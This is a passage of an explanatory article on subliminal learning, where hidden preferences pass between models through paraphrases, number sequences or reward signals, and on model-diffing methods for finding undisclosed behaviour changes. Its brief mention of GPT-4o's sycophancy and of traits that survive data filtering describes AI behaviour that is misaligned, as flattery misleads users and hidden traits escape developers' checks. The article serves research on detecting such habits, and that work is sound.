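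The copy trained on the dolphin-lover's paraphrases named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not clearly above zero for owls. It was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal, and the dolphin-lover's faithful paraphrases of complaints about dolphins still raised the preference for them by 18.1 points.

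But the effect may depend on how the developer trains the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that traits passed through number sequences only when training used an adapter of a suitable size, and not when it updated all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, Qwen chose wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to its original 8.9%. This explanation might apply to the dolphins too, but OpenAI does not disclose how the fine-tuning service used in that experiment works.

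Other results make the effect harder to dismiss. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote the answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token than when it imitated the teacher's text.

A reward signal can also carry a hidden preference. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two small student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge given a favourite animal scored the lists. Each student saw only its own lists and their scores. The student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. Removing only the part of the reward that varied with the judge's favourite eliminated the effect. The shifts were small, and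 in several cases the animal the student named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

Imitation is enough to explain the spread of a word like "goblin", and none of these experiments shows that a hidden route contributed. But they do mean that filtering the dataset cannot guarantee that the new model is free of the old habit. The developer still has to test for it, preferably both with and without the prompt that first produced it.

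### Comparing versions without a target

OpenAI counted its chatbot's mentions of goblins because one employee happened to bring them up. Researchers have been trying to rely less on luck to find such habits. They use model diffing, which compares two models and lists the differences without needing to know in advance which faults to look for.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both models 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "this version uses more tables". A judge then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appeared and how reliably it identified which version wrote an answer.

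The team compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer preview used more tables and more mathematical notation. Google had documented neither change. A direct count confirmed both increases, with tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers and formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

The method is weaker on rare habits. If goblin mentions rose from 4 to 11 in 10,000 answers, as in the earlier example, 1,000 prompts would produce about one mention at most from either version. The researchers had a similar problem with a model trained to assume its user was a woman, which they missed because few of their prompts gave the model a chance to show it. Repeating the comparison under each personality's system prompt would have given OpenAI a better chance of catching the goblin habit, since it was so concentrated in Nerdy.

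For single words, counting them over a large body of text may work better. Juzek and Ward compared how often each word appeared in more than two million words from each of their two models, and found 814 that the chat model used significantly more. The list included plausible tics such as "underscore" but also oddities such as "radar", so a person would still have to decide which changes mattered. A company with millions of daily answers could run the same count after every release.

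Model diffing can also compare models' internal activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a network to describe this activity in two models using one shared dictionary of features, with some entries reserved for each model alone. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In a synthetic test, reserving entries helped the method find more of the true differences but usually produced more false positives too.

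They suggest that such a comparison could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release. That is uncertain, because the previous version was also sycophantic. A search for features that only one model has could miss a habit that both versions share but one shows far more often. The goblin references were also a shared habit that became more frequent between versions.
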